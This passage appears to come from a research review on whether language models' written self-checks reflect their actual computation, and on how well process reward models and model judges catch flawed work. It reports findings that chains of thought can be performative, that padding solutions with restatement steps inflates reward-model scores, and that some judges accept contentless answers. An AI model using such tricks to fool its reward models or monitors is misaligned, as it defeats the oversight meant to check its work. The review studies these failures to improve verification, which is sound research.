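| Kimi K3 | 52.5% | 11.8% | 5.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 50.0% | 22.8% | 5.9% |
| MiniMax M3 | 10.5% | 3.9% | 11.1% |
| Doubao 2.1 Pro | 85.6% | 15.8% | 1.8% |

For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the last two rates are almost equal, which is a sign of a performative check unless the model also replaced many wrong answers with other wrong ones. MiniMax M3 changed right answers to wrong ones at a higher rate than it corrected wrong ones. Its accuracy still rose by 2.3 points, but only because it started with many more wrong answers than right ones.

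These figures cover only puzzles with both a first and a final answer available, which can be a small subset. The percentages for GPT-5.5 are consistent with as few as two repairs among 34 wrong answers. The average length of the visible reasoning also varies, from 105 characters per puzzle for GPT-5.6 Sol to about 19,200 for Kimi K3. The models with the shortest transcripts may do most of their checking in reasoning that isn't visible.

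Guo and colleagues also found many checks that produced useful information the model then failed to use. In 33–67% of the transcripts where a model explicitly noticed a conflict between its answer and the clues, no effective revision followed. Doubao 2.1 Pro reached a better interpretation of the puzzle 1,084 times but failed to keep it in 653 of those cases. The reasoning before the conflict may be part of the problem. When the researchers removed it and let models continue from the conflict, the models kept their wrong answer less often but found the right one only modestly more often.

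### When someone else finds the error

In all these counts the model had to notice its own mistake. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, removed that difficulty. They asked eight models, all since surpassed, to supply questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test whose questions have an obvious but wrong answer. Each question had to have one correct answer, be clear and fairly simple, and not copy an existing item. Three models judged the questions, and a single failing mark was enough to reject one. The researchers then told each model which of its questions had failed, and the model wrote a critique and tried again.

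The pass rate rose from 23.0% to 44.1%, so the second attempt repaired about 27% of the failures. The judges had already identified those failures, so the 27% doesn't measure how many a check would catch. The critiques didn't clearly cause the improvement either, because asking for replacements without a critique worked about as well as giving instructions or keywords. Critiques that explained the failure did somewhat better.

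When a retry failed, it failed in the same way as before 85.4% of the time. Chance alone would have produced 74.7%, because some kinds of failure were so common. The excess of about 11 points is therefore the better measure of how persistent the errors were. The judges' agreement with human markers was only moderate (0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

In one transcript, o4-mini cited a rule in its critique without applying it. The model chose a well-known riddle about lily pads and stated that it was not part of the test, although it is one of the test's original questions. On the second attempt, the model justified its choice and submitted the riddle again.

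Other prompts may work better. Chen and colleagues took 62 transcripts in which a model had failed to correct a wrong answer, cut them off after that answer, and prompted the model to consider why the attempt had failed and how to change its strategy. The model then got 43 of the 62 right. But the researchers had selected only wrong answers, so the test could not show whether the prompt would also lead the model to change right answers to wrong ones. Like the early self-critique experiments by Huang and colleagues, this suggests that models can fix many errors once someone else has identified them.

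### Is confirmation just caution?

A defender of reflection could reply that most careful checks confirm what they examine, and that they are worth making for the few that don't. For Qwen3-8B, reflection took 29% of the tokens and lowered the share of wrong answers from 18.8% to 15.3%, a reduction of almost a fifth. Those tokens would be well spent wherever a wrong answer has serious consequences.

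Experiments that remove checks support part of this reply. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer, it used 29.9% fewer tokens, but its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. Whenever Long and colleagues detected a recheck, they interrupted it with a sentence saying that the result needed no further checking. Average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 2.5 points across three models, so some of the rechecks had been useful.

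Many other rechecks were unnecessary. In a second version, Long and colleagues looked up the 30 most similar rechecks in a collection of past cases and interrupted the model only if more than 80% of those had been unnecessary. This shortened the reasoning by about 8–9%, while accuracy rose by about half a point for two models and fell by 0.9 points for the third. Liu and colleagues used a simpler method. They had found that models were less confident about the opening word of a self-affirming reflection than about that of other reflections, so they blocked the word "wait" whenever the model gave it a low probability. This shortened output by 8.4% to 18.7% and changed average accuracy by at most 0.7 points in either direction. These results somewhat overstate the method's performance because they come from the best of five probability cut-offs for each model. Developers can also train models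 to skip needless checks.

Kang and colleagues and Long and colleagues both found more reflection on MATH500 than on the harder AIME problems, the opposite of what we would expect if reflection were caution aimed at likely errors. This may be partly because models check hard problems earlier, while they are still working towards an answer. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, counted an average of 19.1 such local checks per transcript, compared with 6.1 checks of a whole answer. When a local check explicitly corrected a step, the new version was more likely than the old one to be right and to contribute to a correct final answer. A count that begins at the first answer misses these earlier checks, so it probably understates how much models gain from checking.

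In the invented example, too, checking raises the model's accuracy from 80.0% to 81.8%, which may well be worth the extra computation even though the confirmations are weak evidence.

### What models learn from reflections

Models improve when trained on reflections, which seems odd if reflections repair so little. Kang and colleagues investigated this by fine-tuning two small models, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on transcripts written by stronger ones. They made six training sets with different amounts of reflection by cutting every transcript at its first candidate answer for one set, at its second for the next, and so on up to the sixth. Each set contained 28 million tokens, so the set with the most reflection covered about half as many problems as the set with the least (3,405 versus 6,754).

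Models trained on the most reflection were 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on the least. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain. Correcting first answers added only 0.3 points, even though the models wrote an average of 5,636 more tokens of reflection per problem. The researchers suggest that the extra reflections exposed the models to more ways of solving each problem.

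These transcripts may have contained little correction to learn from, because the researchers had kept only those that reached the right answer and stated it more than six times. They therefore ran a second experiment on about 6,000 problems, varying the share of transcripts with a corrective reflection from 0% to 100%. After a wrong candidate answer, the next one was right 5.0–5.9% of the time for the Llama model and 3.6–4.6% for the Qwen model, with no upward trend as the share grew.

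Reinforcement learning improved first answers by 7.7 points in a 7-billion-parameter model and 4.6 points in a 32-billion-parameter one, but it increased the contribution of reflection by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. Longer checks in a newly trained model are therefore poor evidence that it has become better at finding its own mistakes.

### What transcripts cannot show about cause

An answer can change after a check without the check having caused it, because a model that tries again will sometimes get a different result, as the plain retries in the test-question experiment showed. Comparing transcripts with and without a change of course can mislead in the other direction, by making changes of course look more harmful than they are. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026), transcripts from a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, ended in a right answer 2.57% of the time if the model changed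 course midway and 16.44% if it didn't. Changing course may have done harm, but models probably also do it more often on problems they are already failing.

Removing checks is a better test of cause, but when Long and colleagues inserted a sentence to stop a recheck, they also told the model that the result was fine. Their experiment therefore measures the combined effect of losing the check and receiving that assurance.

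The wording of a transcript is also an unreliable guide to how its steps depend on each other. Lee and colleagues measured how much each step influenced later ones, and the results did not match the links that readers would draw between steps, such as between a check and the result it examines. A model's answer may even be fixed before the model writes the check. Researchers can test for this only by altering the text or by probing the model's internal activations.

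## Experiments on whether written self-checks reflect the computation

To find out whether a model's answer was already fixed when it wrote a check, some researchers work out what it would answer at each point in its chain of thought. Others alter the chain, or the model itself, and see whether the answer changes.

Researchers commonly track the answer in three ways. In forced answering, they cut the chain off partway, add a prompt for an immediate final answer, and record the probability the model gives each option. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict the model's eventual answer from its activations up to a given point. Activations are the numbers the model computes internally for each token. A text monitor is a second language model that reads only the written chain up to that point and identifies the answer the chain has reached, if any. When the probe can predict the answer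 long before the monitor can identify it, the text lags behind the computation.

### Easy questions and hard ones

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied all three methods to DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. They used two multiple-choice tests with four options per question, MMLU-Redux, which mostly requires recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions that take several steps. A probe that used the activations of a single token did little better than guessing. A probe that combined the activations of all tokens so far predicted the final answer on MMLU-Redux with 88% accuracy, averaged over all points in the chain.

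They define performativity as the gap in accuracy between the probe (or forced answering) and the monitor at the same point in the chain. Accuracy here means predicting the model's own final answer, whether or not that answer is right. They also calculate a performativity rate, the average difference between the slopes of the two accuracy curves over the chain. A rate near zero means that the monitor's accuracy from reading the text improves about as fast as the probe's.

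| Model and test | Performativity rate | Tokens saved by stopping early | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 67.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 33.4% | 100.8% |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 61.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 26.1% | 98.2% |

The last two columns come from a summary of *Reasoning Theater* by Goodfire, the company where most of the researchers work. They show the results of stopping the model as soon as the probe is 95% confident and submitting the probe's answer. The paper's abstract reports savings of up to 80% on MMLU-Redux.

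On the recall questions, the probe was accurate from the start, and the monitor reached similar accuracy later. One question was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe's confidence was over 90% before R1 wrote any reasoning, and it didn't change as R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through the four options three times. On the hard questions, R1's probe and monitor both started near chance and improved together.

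The contrast is weaker for GPT-OSS, whose rate on hard questions was still about half its rate on easy ones. The monitor could also answer "N/A" when the text was insufficient, so some of the gap may come from the monitor giving that answer too readily. Results from smaller models trained on R1's output support the idea that difficulty matters. On the same recall questions, the probe for the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, started near chance.

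Goodfire does not accuse the models of deception. Training mainly rewards right answers, so it does little to make a model show when it has settled on one. The length of a chain of thought is also a poor measure of how much work a problem needed. *Performative Thinking?* studied models trained from scratch to solve mazes, where the number of search steps required is known exactly. Their chains were often far too long even for trivial mazes, and on unfamiliar mazes length was only loosely related to difficulty.

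### What "wait" shows about confidence

*Reasoning Theater* also contains evidence that some apparent changes of mind are real. In 215 of 522 R1 responses to MMLU-Redux questions, the probe's confidence never fell below 90%. In these responses, 2.0% of steps were reconsiderations, sudden realisations or backtracking, compared with 4.5% in the others. Boppana and colleagues conclude that such moments reflect real uncertainty.

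According to the abstract, these moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. The figures above don't support so strong a claim, because the confident responses still contained these moments at almost half the usual rate. The moments in those confident responses are the best candidates for empty checks.

It is also unclear whether written reconsiderations follow shifts in the model's answer probabilities. The researchers looked for cases where the probability of the leading answer changed by 20% from one step to the next, and checked whether a "wait" or similar moment followed within ten steps. For R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were twice as common after such shifts. This wasn't true on GPQA-Diamond, and for GPT-OSS the reconsiderations tended to come before the shifts. Changing the window or the threshold changed the results substantially. Harder questions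 may produce both more uncertainty and more "wait", without either causing the other.

### Why an early answer does not make a check empty

A check written after the answer becomes decodable can still change that answer, as happened in another R1 response. The question was what a certain print statement outputs in Python 3. The probe's top prediction was the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as R1 went through the options. At step 38, R1's text brought up the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer. Anyone who had dismissed the text after the 90% reading as performative would have missed this change.

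Boppana and colleagues found that their probes were well calibrated, so a prediction made with 95% confidence should be wrong about one time in twenty. Checks are useful for catching that one error. In the other nineteen cases, a check that would have caught an error looks the same as one that couldn't have, because both leave the answer unchanged. Counting confirmations therefore doesn't distinguish the two kinds of check, and looking at activations doesn't remove this problem.

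The accuracy lost by stopping early is a rough measure of how much the remaining text helped. On MMLU-Redux, R1 lost 3.3% of its original accuracy and GPT-OSS lost 5.1%, though mistakes by the probe may have caused part of this loss. On GPQA-Diamond, R1 lost none. The text written after the probe became confident therefore added little accuracy on average. This is good evidence that the text was inefficient, but weak evidence that the checks in it could not have found an error.

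### Nine models, step by step

The same inference is central to *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine open models on seven benchmarks. It used the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate activations directly into next-token probabilities. The paper counted a model as committed at a given step if the probability of the right answer was above 0.3, and counted the text as having arrived once the right answer appeared in it. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps on average.

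Five overlapping detectors then sorted 168,302 mismatches. Of these, 58.0% were what the researchers call confabulated steps, where the text and the activations disagreed but the probability of the right answer barely moved. In 314 responses with such steps, the leading answer never changed during a confabulated step. The researchers argue that genuine verification would have led to at least some revisions.

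This argument is partly circular, because a step counted as confabulated only if it left the probability almost unchanged. The method also tracks only the right answer, so it can't show when a model has settled on a wrong one, which is when a check matters most. The text can be useful even when agreement is low. Agreement was lowest on ProsQA, a planning task where models scored near zero without a chain of thought and above 94% with one.

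Li and colleagues also ran two experiments that intervene on the chain. In the first, they cut responses off at a confabulated step and forced the model to answer. Accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher than after a cut at a random step and 2.8 points higher than after a cut one or two steps away. But they had chosen the confabulated step at which the right answer was most probable, which would favour this result even if later steps did useful work. On MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, accuracy did not differ from that after a nearby cut.

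The second experiment is more convincing. They kept the whole chain but replaced one confabulated step with text of the same length from a response to another question. Accuracy fell by a statistically insignificant 0.2 points, compared with about 2 points when they replaced a neighbouring or random step. Confabulated steps therefore mattered less than others, although replacing any single step rarely changed the answer. The exception was PrOntoQA, a logic test, where replacing a confabulated step lowered accuracy by 8.8 points, so many of those steps evidently affected the answer.

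### Altering a single check

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, scored the effect of each step separately. They changed the numbers in a step by 1 to 3, demanded a final answer immediately afterwards, and measured how much the probability of the model's original answer changed. (If a step had no numbers, they deleted it.) They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered as well. The second version matters because a correct check may be redundant when the earlier work is right but rescue the answer when it is wrong. A step's score is

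½ × (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

Steps that scored 0.005 or less counted as decorative. On the MATH benchmark, these made up nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps, about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Most of the decorative steps were calculations, but some were self-checks. When the researchers deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps, Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy, whereas deleting high-scoring steps quickly reduced it.

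In one decorative check, a model had calculated the side of an octagon as 10√2 − 10, or about 4.14 inches. It then wrote "wait", calculated √2 to more decimal places and got 4.14 again. In another, Nemotron3-Nano checked that a trigonometric expression simplified to cot x. After the researchers altered the numbers, the algebra in the check made no sense and ended in a different expression, but the model's confidence in cot x changed by less than one part in a hundred billion.

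That looks like an idle check, one whose result changes nothing that follows. But ignoring a garbled line of algebra may be the right response, and a more plausible error might have had more effect. The model also had to answer immediately, so the check could not lead to further work, even if it normally would have.

Zhao and colleagues found stronger evidence of idle checks, which don't affect the answer, in cases where the earlier steps were wrong and the self-check was correct, but the model still gave the wrong answer. They took the average difference in activations between high-scoring and low-scoring steps and added it to the activations at the check. At best, this made the model answer correctly in about 51% of these cases, so the checks contained information that the model could use but had not used.

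*Thought Anchors* (2025) describes a test that lets the model keep reasoning after a sentence in its chain is replaced. Researchers regenerate the chain from that sentence many times and compare the final answers with those from chains that kept the original. In two models distilled from R1, sentences that set out a plan or dealt with uncertainty had more influence than those that did a calculation or recalled a fact. A "wait" may therefore matter because of what it leads the model to try next, which a test that requires an immediate answer would miss.

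Any test that alters text must also account for where the answer appears. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave a 3-billion-parameter model worked solutions to grade-school problems and corrupted the last third of each. Accuracy fell by 76 points when the solutions ended with a line stating the answer. When Garcia removed that line but kept all the reasoning, accuracy fell by only 4 points. In another test, correct reasoning ended with a wrong answer line. Models with 7 billion parameters got almost every problem wrong, while a 32-billion-parameter model followed the wrong line only about 1% of the time.

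A check might seem important merely because it repeats the answer, or unimportant because the model can read the answer elsewhere. Garcia found that when models generated the reasoning themselves, they had settled on their answers early in fewer than 5% of cases. How a model reads a finished solution can therefore be a poor guide to how it produces one.

### Planting a false thought

Another approach is to give the model text that a check should reject. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, placed unhelpful text at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. The text was vague rambling, reasoning about an unrelated question, reasoning about a slightly different version of the question, or a mistaken attempt at the question itself. In one problem, the task was to find the value of a polynomial at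 8, which is 3/56. The mistaken attempt gave 1/9 and included a statement that the calculation could be trusted.

The experiments tested models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, distilled from R1, on mathematics, science and coding problems. When asked directly, most of the models could identify three of the four kinds of unhelpful text, but not mistaken attempts. When the text was already part of their own reasoning, all four kinds lowered accuracy. Unrelated reasoning was among the most harmful. The models easily recognised it when asked, but tended to carry on with the unrelated question when it appeared in their own reasoning. With short pieces of unrelated text, larger models did worse than smaller ones.

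The researchers then added "But wait, let me think again" to the end of the planted text. This greatly improved accuracy when the text was a mistaken attempt or a complete solution to the altered question, but accuracy stayed well below what the models achieved when starting afresh. The improvement was small for the other kinds of text. The phrase can therefore prompt a real re-examination, but the re-examination is often unsuccessful.

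These experiments come closer to measuring a catch rate than experiments that only track a model's confidence. But a weaker model wrote the mistaken attempts, so the results may not apply to a model's own errors. Many of the planted texts also stated a final answer, so the effect Garcia found could explain some of the failures to recover.

### Checks that do real work

Researchers have traced a self-check to particular components in at least one simple model. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on CountDown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. Given 20, 14 and 40 and a target of 28, the model tries 40 − 14 + 20, gets 46 and writes "(not 28)". It then tries 40 × 14 / 20 and writes "(this works)". The model always uses this format, so the researchers could examine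 its activations just before each verdict.

Attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Of the model's 576 heads, 33 directed at least 10% of their attention to the target number when the model had found a correct solution. Switching off all 33, or just three of them, made the model reject correct solutions almost every time and keep searching. The verdict therefore depended on information about the target and determined what the model did next.

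The check was also unusually easy, because the target is in the prompt and the model only has to compare two numbers. The test covered only correct solutions, so it doesn't show how many wrong ones the model would accept. A more general 14-billion-parameter model had similar components, but switching them off usually had only a temporary effect. In one case, this larger model first rejected a correct solution and then wrote "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." It apparently had some other way of checking, and here the "wait" fixed a real error.

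*How Large Reasoning Models Solve Problems* extends this to a harder task adapted from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. Two GPT-OSS models solved about 95% of the problems. The researchers corrected wrong self-checks and corrupted right ones, and these changes affected the accuracy of the final solution. This is consistent with *ReasoningFlow*, where the local corrections that Lee, Agarwal and colleagues counted raised the share of correct steps from 64% to 84%.

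In CountDown and the Tower of Hanoi, the model is still searching for a solution when it checks. The evidence for real checking is weakest on easy questions that the model could answer at the start. This difference makes sense, but it doesn't show whether checks on easy questions would catch a wrong first answer.

### An experiment that would separate the two

To find out, researchers could start with responses in which the probe already predicts the right answer with high confidence before a check begins. They would change the earlier work so that it led to a wrong answer, preferably using a mistake the same model had made in another attempt. They would then need to confirm with the probe that the model now favoured the wrong answer. Otherwise, the model might still have the right answer internally and recover without the check.

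The model would then write its own check and continue. In a second copy of each response, the researchers would replace the check with neutral text of the same length, keeping the answer stated in the same places. Suppose 40 of 100 altered responses recover with a check and 35 recover with neutral text. The check then accounts for only 5 of the recoveries. If 75 recover with a check and 35 still recover with neutral text, the check accounts for 40, and it would be a real check even if it had confirmed every original answer. The researchers would also have to run both versions on the unaltered responses, since a check that overturned right answers just as often would still be performative.

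A further version would reverse the check's verdict and let the model continue, to see whether the verdict affects what follows. The Tower of Hanoi experiment did something similar, and Yang and colleagues planted errors, but neither focused on answers that a probe had shown to be settled. Boppana and colleagues identified such answers but planted no errors in the reasoning. Combining these methods would show whether a check on a settled answer can still change it.

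## Testing reward models and model judges on flawed work

A catch rate is easier to measure when the checker is a separate model, because researchers can give it both sound work and work with known flaws and count what it passes. For process reward models, many published error rates come from two collections of mathematics solutions, one with mistakes that models made on their own and one with mistakes planted on purpose.

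### Natural errors and planted ones

In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 3,400 solutions by twelve open models to problems ranging from grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K) to Olympiad mathematics (Omni-MATH). Experts with doctoral-level training looked for the first wrong step in each, using a reference solution. The researchers kept a solution only if three experts, out of at most five, gave the same verdict, and discarded about 30%.

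A checker must name the first wrong step or conclude that there is none. Let d be the share of flawed solutions in which it finds the right step, and s the share of sound solutions it passes. Its score is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2·d·s / (d + s)

The F1 score is low unless a model both passes a high share of sound solutions and locates the error in a high share of flawed ones. On Omni-MATH, the small model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct passed 98.3% of sound solutions but located the error in only 0.9% of flawed ones. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct located 32.0% of the errors but passed only 0.8% of sound solutions. Both models have an F1 below 2%, and each probably gave nearly the same verdict to every solution.

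| Checker | GSM8K: errors located | GSM8K: sound solutions passed | Omni-MATH: errors located | Omni-MATH: sound solutions passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 32.4% | 91.7% | 14.2% | 73.0% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 61.8% | 82.9% | 14.0% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 53.1% | 95.3% | 29.8% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 70.0% | 91.2% | 45.2% | 65.6% |
| o1-mini | 88.9% | 97.9% | 74.8% | 91.7% |

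A checker that rejects a flawed solution but marks the wrong step gets no credit, so the share of errors located is only a lower limit on the catch rate. The PRMs still clearly did worse on the hard problems. Skywork-PRM-7B rejected more than half of the sound Omni-MATH solutions while locating few of the errors, so leniency alone doesn't explain its decline. Choosing a new pass mark for those problems raised its F1 only from 21.0% to 23.1%. The two general models in the lower rows, which wrote out an assessment before giving a verdict, did better. Researchers still use the benchmark, and in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), the best overall result came from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, an older model trained on many step labels.

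To build *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o introduce errors into solutions that people had labelled entirely correct. The benchmark has 6,216 problems with 83,456 labelled steps, in nine categories. The errors include steps that contradict earlier ones, apply a theorem where it doesn't hold, or omit a necessary condition. One category contains only correct alternative solutions. Volunteers inspected 10% of the problems and judged more than 92% of the modifications correct.

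The benchmark's PRMScore is a weighted sum:

PRMScore = w₁·F1(flawed steps) + w₂·F1(sound steps)

F1 has its usual meaning here, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so the two benchmarks' scores are not comparable. Random guessing scores 50 and people score 83.8. The best models, o1-mini and a reasoning version of Gemini 2.0, scored 68.8, and the best PRM scored 68.2.

### How many flawed steps get through

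Agrawal and colleagues list the two rates behind some of these scores. The table adds one PRM from Song and colleagues' paper. The table's last column is s/a, the factor by which a pass multiplies the odds that a step is sound.

| Checker | Sound steps passed (s) | Flawed steps passed (a) | s/a |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B | 95.0% | 87.0% | 1.1 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 78.8% | 1.2 |
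| Qwen-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 69.3% | 1.4 |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 49.1% | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 41.8% | 2.0 |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 26.1% | 2.0 |

RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B comes close to a performative check on PRMBench. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (Qwen-PRM-7B) is better, but its approval is still only weak evidence that a step is sound. About 84% of all steps in the benchmark are sound, and 88% of the steps it approves are. Its rejections are more informative, because about 55% of the steps it rejects are flawed, compared with 16% of all steps.

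Agrawal and colleagues conclude that PRMs consistently give flawed steps too much credit, but GenPRM-7B doesn't fit that description well. It rejects nearly half of the sound steps, and a pass from it is as strong evidence that a step is sound as a pass from GPT-4o.

The false-accept rates also depend on what PRMBench counts as a flaw. Two of its categories cover redundant or circular steps, which Song and colleagues include because they waste computation, although a redundant step doesn't make a solution wrong. These categories supply a little over a quarter of the flawed steps. If Qwen-PRM-7B accepted all of them, it still accepted about 58% of the others, which is better than its overall rate of 69% but still poor.

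Agrawal and colleagues attribute the leniency of PRMs to their training data. In PRM800K, the step labels that Lightman and colleagues collected, 73.1% of steps are correct but only 14.2% of whole solutions are, because one wrong step makes a whole solution wrong. PRMs usually learn to predict such labels one step at a time. A PRM that could not distinguish sound steps from flawed ones would do best by giving every step a 73% chance of being correct, and with a pass mark of 50% it would pass everything. A PRM with some skill starts from the same odds of 2.7 to 1 that a step is correct, so it rejects a step only if the evidence for a flaw outweighs those odds.

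This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. If the odds were the only problem, raising the pass mark would correct it, but a higher pass mark also rejects more sound steps. Zheng and colleagues also found that a PRM they had trained on PRM800K, despite that dataset's imbalance, did better on hard problems than PRMs trained on automatic labels. Math-Shepherd, for example, automatically rates a step by how often solutions that continue from it reach the right final answer. But models often reach right answers through wrong steps. The experts found errors in 3.5% of solutions with a right final answer on GSM8K and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. Automatic labels may therefore train a PRM to rate many wrong steps as good.

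A process reward model (PRM) can be bad at finding errors and still be useful for choosing between solutions. Song and colleagues had seven PRMs choose among eight solutions to each problem. Averaged over two benchmarks, their picks were right 72.7–75.1% of the time, compared with 56.1% for a majority vote. Math-Shepherd scored 47.0 on PRMBench, below random guessing, but picked solutions slightly better than Qwen-PRM-7B. Across the seven PRMs, skill at finding errors was almost unrelated to skill at picking solutions. Wrong solutions may differ from right ones in many ways besides the flawed step, and a PRM can use those differences without finding the flaw. Good results at picking solutions, which were the main early argument for PRMs, are therefore weak evidence that a PRM would catch a particular mistake.

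### Edits that should and should not change a score

Another way to test a PRM is to edit a solution and see how the score changes. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reward Under Attack*, using GPT-4o to edit ProcessBench solutions. Some edits preserved the meaning, by rephrasing the solution or by adding or removing redundant words. Others corrupted the solution, by inserting a false assumption or pairing the solution with an unrelated question. A good PRM's score should barely move after an edit that preserves the meaning and fall sharply after a corruption.

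| Edit | Skywork-PRM-7B | Qwen-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing or changing the wordiness | Nearly always moved by less than 0.1 | Nearly always moved by less than 0.1 |
| Inserting a false assumption | Weaker falls, spread over a wide range | Fell by 1 for some solutions but hardly moved for many others |
| Substituting another question | Typically fell by about 0.8 | Hardly moved |

Qwen-PRM-7B continued to approve solutions that answered a different question from the one asked, which a reader who glanced at the question would reject. This may be because the two PRMs learned to predict different things. Skywork's PRM estimates the chance that a solution will succeed, which depends heavily on whether the solution matches the question. Qwen's PRM identifies the first wrong step, and a solution to a different problem may contain no step that is wrong in itself.

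Tiwari and colleagues summarise their results by calling PRMs "fluency detectors" rather than verifiers of reasoning, but these edits don't establish that. Both PRMs ignored changes of style, as a good verifier should, and each detected at least one kind of corruption. The edits also didn't test fluency directly, because solutions rephrased by GPT-4o are still fluent. A direct test would need clumsy but correct solutions as well. The researchers have better evidence for the claim from training models against a PRM.

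In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) changed the structure of solutions but kept their final answers. They added steps that restated or verified earlier work, reordered steps that didn't depend on each other, or inserted phrases such as "clearly" and "by definition". The test covered five process reward models and 4,687 solutions, about half of which had a planted error. Three annotators examined a sample of 500 edited solutions and found that reordering damaged the reasoning in 11.3% of cases and the other edits in less than 4%. The researchers removed the damaged solutions.

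The added steps are the most relevant edit here, because they are performative checks inserted into the work itself. They raised Qwen-PRM's score by more than 10% in 47.6% of solutions. Shihab and colleagues show how this can happen when a PRM's score for a solution is the average over its steps. If k steps have an average score of r and someone adds m steps with an average of t, the score changes by

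m / (k + m) × (t − r)

For example, if five steps average 0.6 and three added restatements average 0.9, the score rises to about 0.71, though any error is still there. Multiplying the step probabilities, as Lightman and colleagues did, avoids this weakness because another factor of at most 1 cannot raise the product.

These results may be compatible with those of Tiwari and colleagues, who found that wordiness barely changed the same PRM's scores, although the two seem to conflict. A rise from 0.30 to 0.34 is more than 10% but less than 0.1, so it counts as inflation by one measure and as stability by the other. Tiwari and colleagues also scored each solution by its lowest step score, which adding good steps doesn't raise.

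Higher scores matter less if sound and flawed solutions gain equally, because raising the pass mark would cancel the effect. Shihab and colleagues therefore also measured how well scores tracked correctness. Math-Shepherd's scores had a correlation of only 0.38 with correctness, and reordering the steps reduced it by 0.15.

### Model judges and their lean towards acceptance

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in the automatic checks that developers use to reward models. They found that whether a check tends to reject right answers or pass wrong ones depends on what it tests and who built it. Programs that compare a final answer with an answer key mostly err by rejecting right answers written in an unexpected format. On the MATH-500 benchmark, one such program rejected 10.4% of right answers and passed no wrong ones. A language model judging answers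 on the same benchmark rejected 16.2% of right answers and passed 33.6% of wrong ones, so it passed right answers at about 2.5 times the rate of wrong ones.

Model judges generally lean towards acceptance, but some lean towards rejection. AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model, passed only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. Code tests also tend to accept wrong solutions because they cover too few cases, but tests written by language models can reject correct ones. In one study, 61.9% of the tests that models wrote to repair a benchmark were defective and rejected the known correct solution.

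Some model judges approve answers with no content. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers submitted a single symbol, such as a colon, or a stock opening phrase instead of an answer. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. These inputs are too unusual to show how often the judges would miss an ordinary mistake.

One judge without a reference answer caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. If it passed 95% of right answers in both cases, s/a (the pass rate for right answers divided by the pass rate for wrong ones) would have fallen from about 3.0 to 1.1. The judge also rejected 49.0% of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. A judge like this is least useful on strong models' answers to hard questions, which people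 are also least able to judge for themselves.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, examined how a small judge, Qwen3-8B, reaches wrong verdicts. When it missed an error, its written assessment tended to repeat the faulty step without recalculating it. For example, one solution simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44 instead of x + 59, and the judge agreed. When the researchers altered the judge's activations at the paragraph break just before it assessed each step, it calculated that −16 + 100 is 84 and rejected the simplification.

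The judge was therefore already inclined to accept or reject before it wrote the assessment, much as some reasoning models settle on an answer before writing a self-check. But the altered judge also did a calculation that it had previously skipped, so the inclination seems to affect how thoroughly the judge checks as well as what it concludes. Zhou and colleagues found that when they applied the same change to every step, the judge caught more errors but also rejected more sound solutions.

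### Checking a relative's work

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) examined whether it matters whose work a judge checks. The study tested 37 open models on nine tasks, including Sudoku, mathematics and graduate-level science questions. Its measure, verifier gain, is the share of passed answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right, so a check that only looks like checking has a gain of zero.

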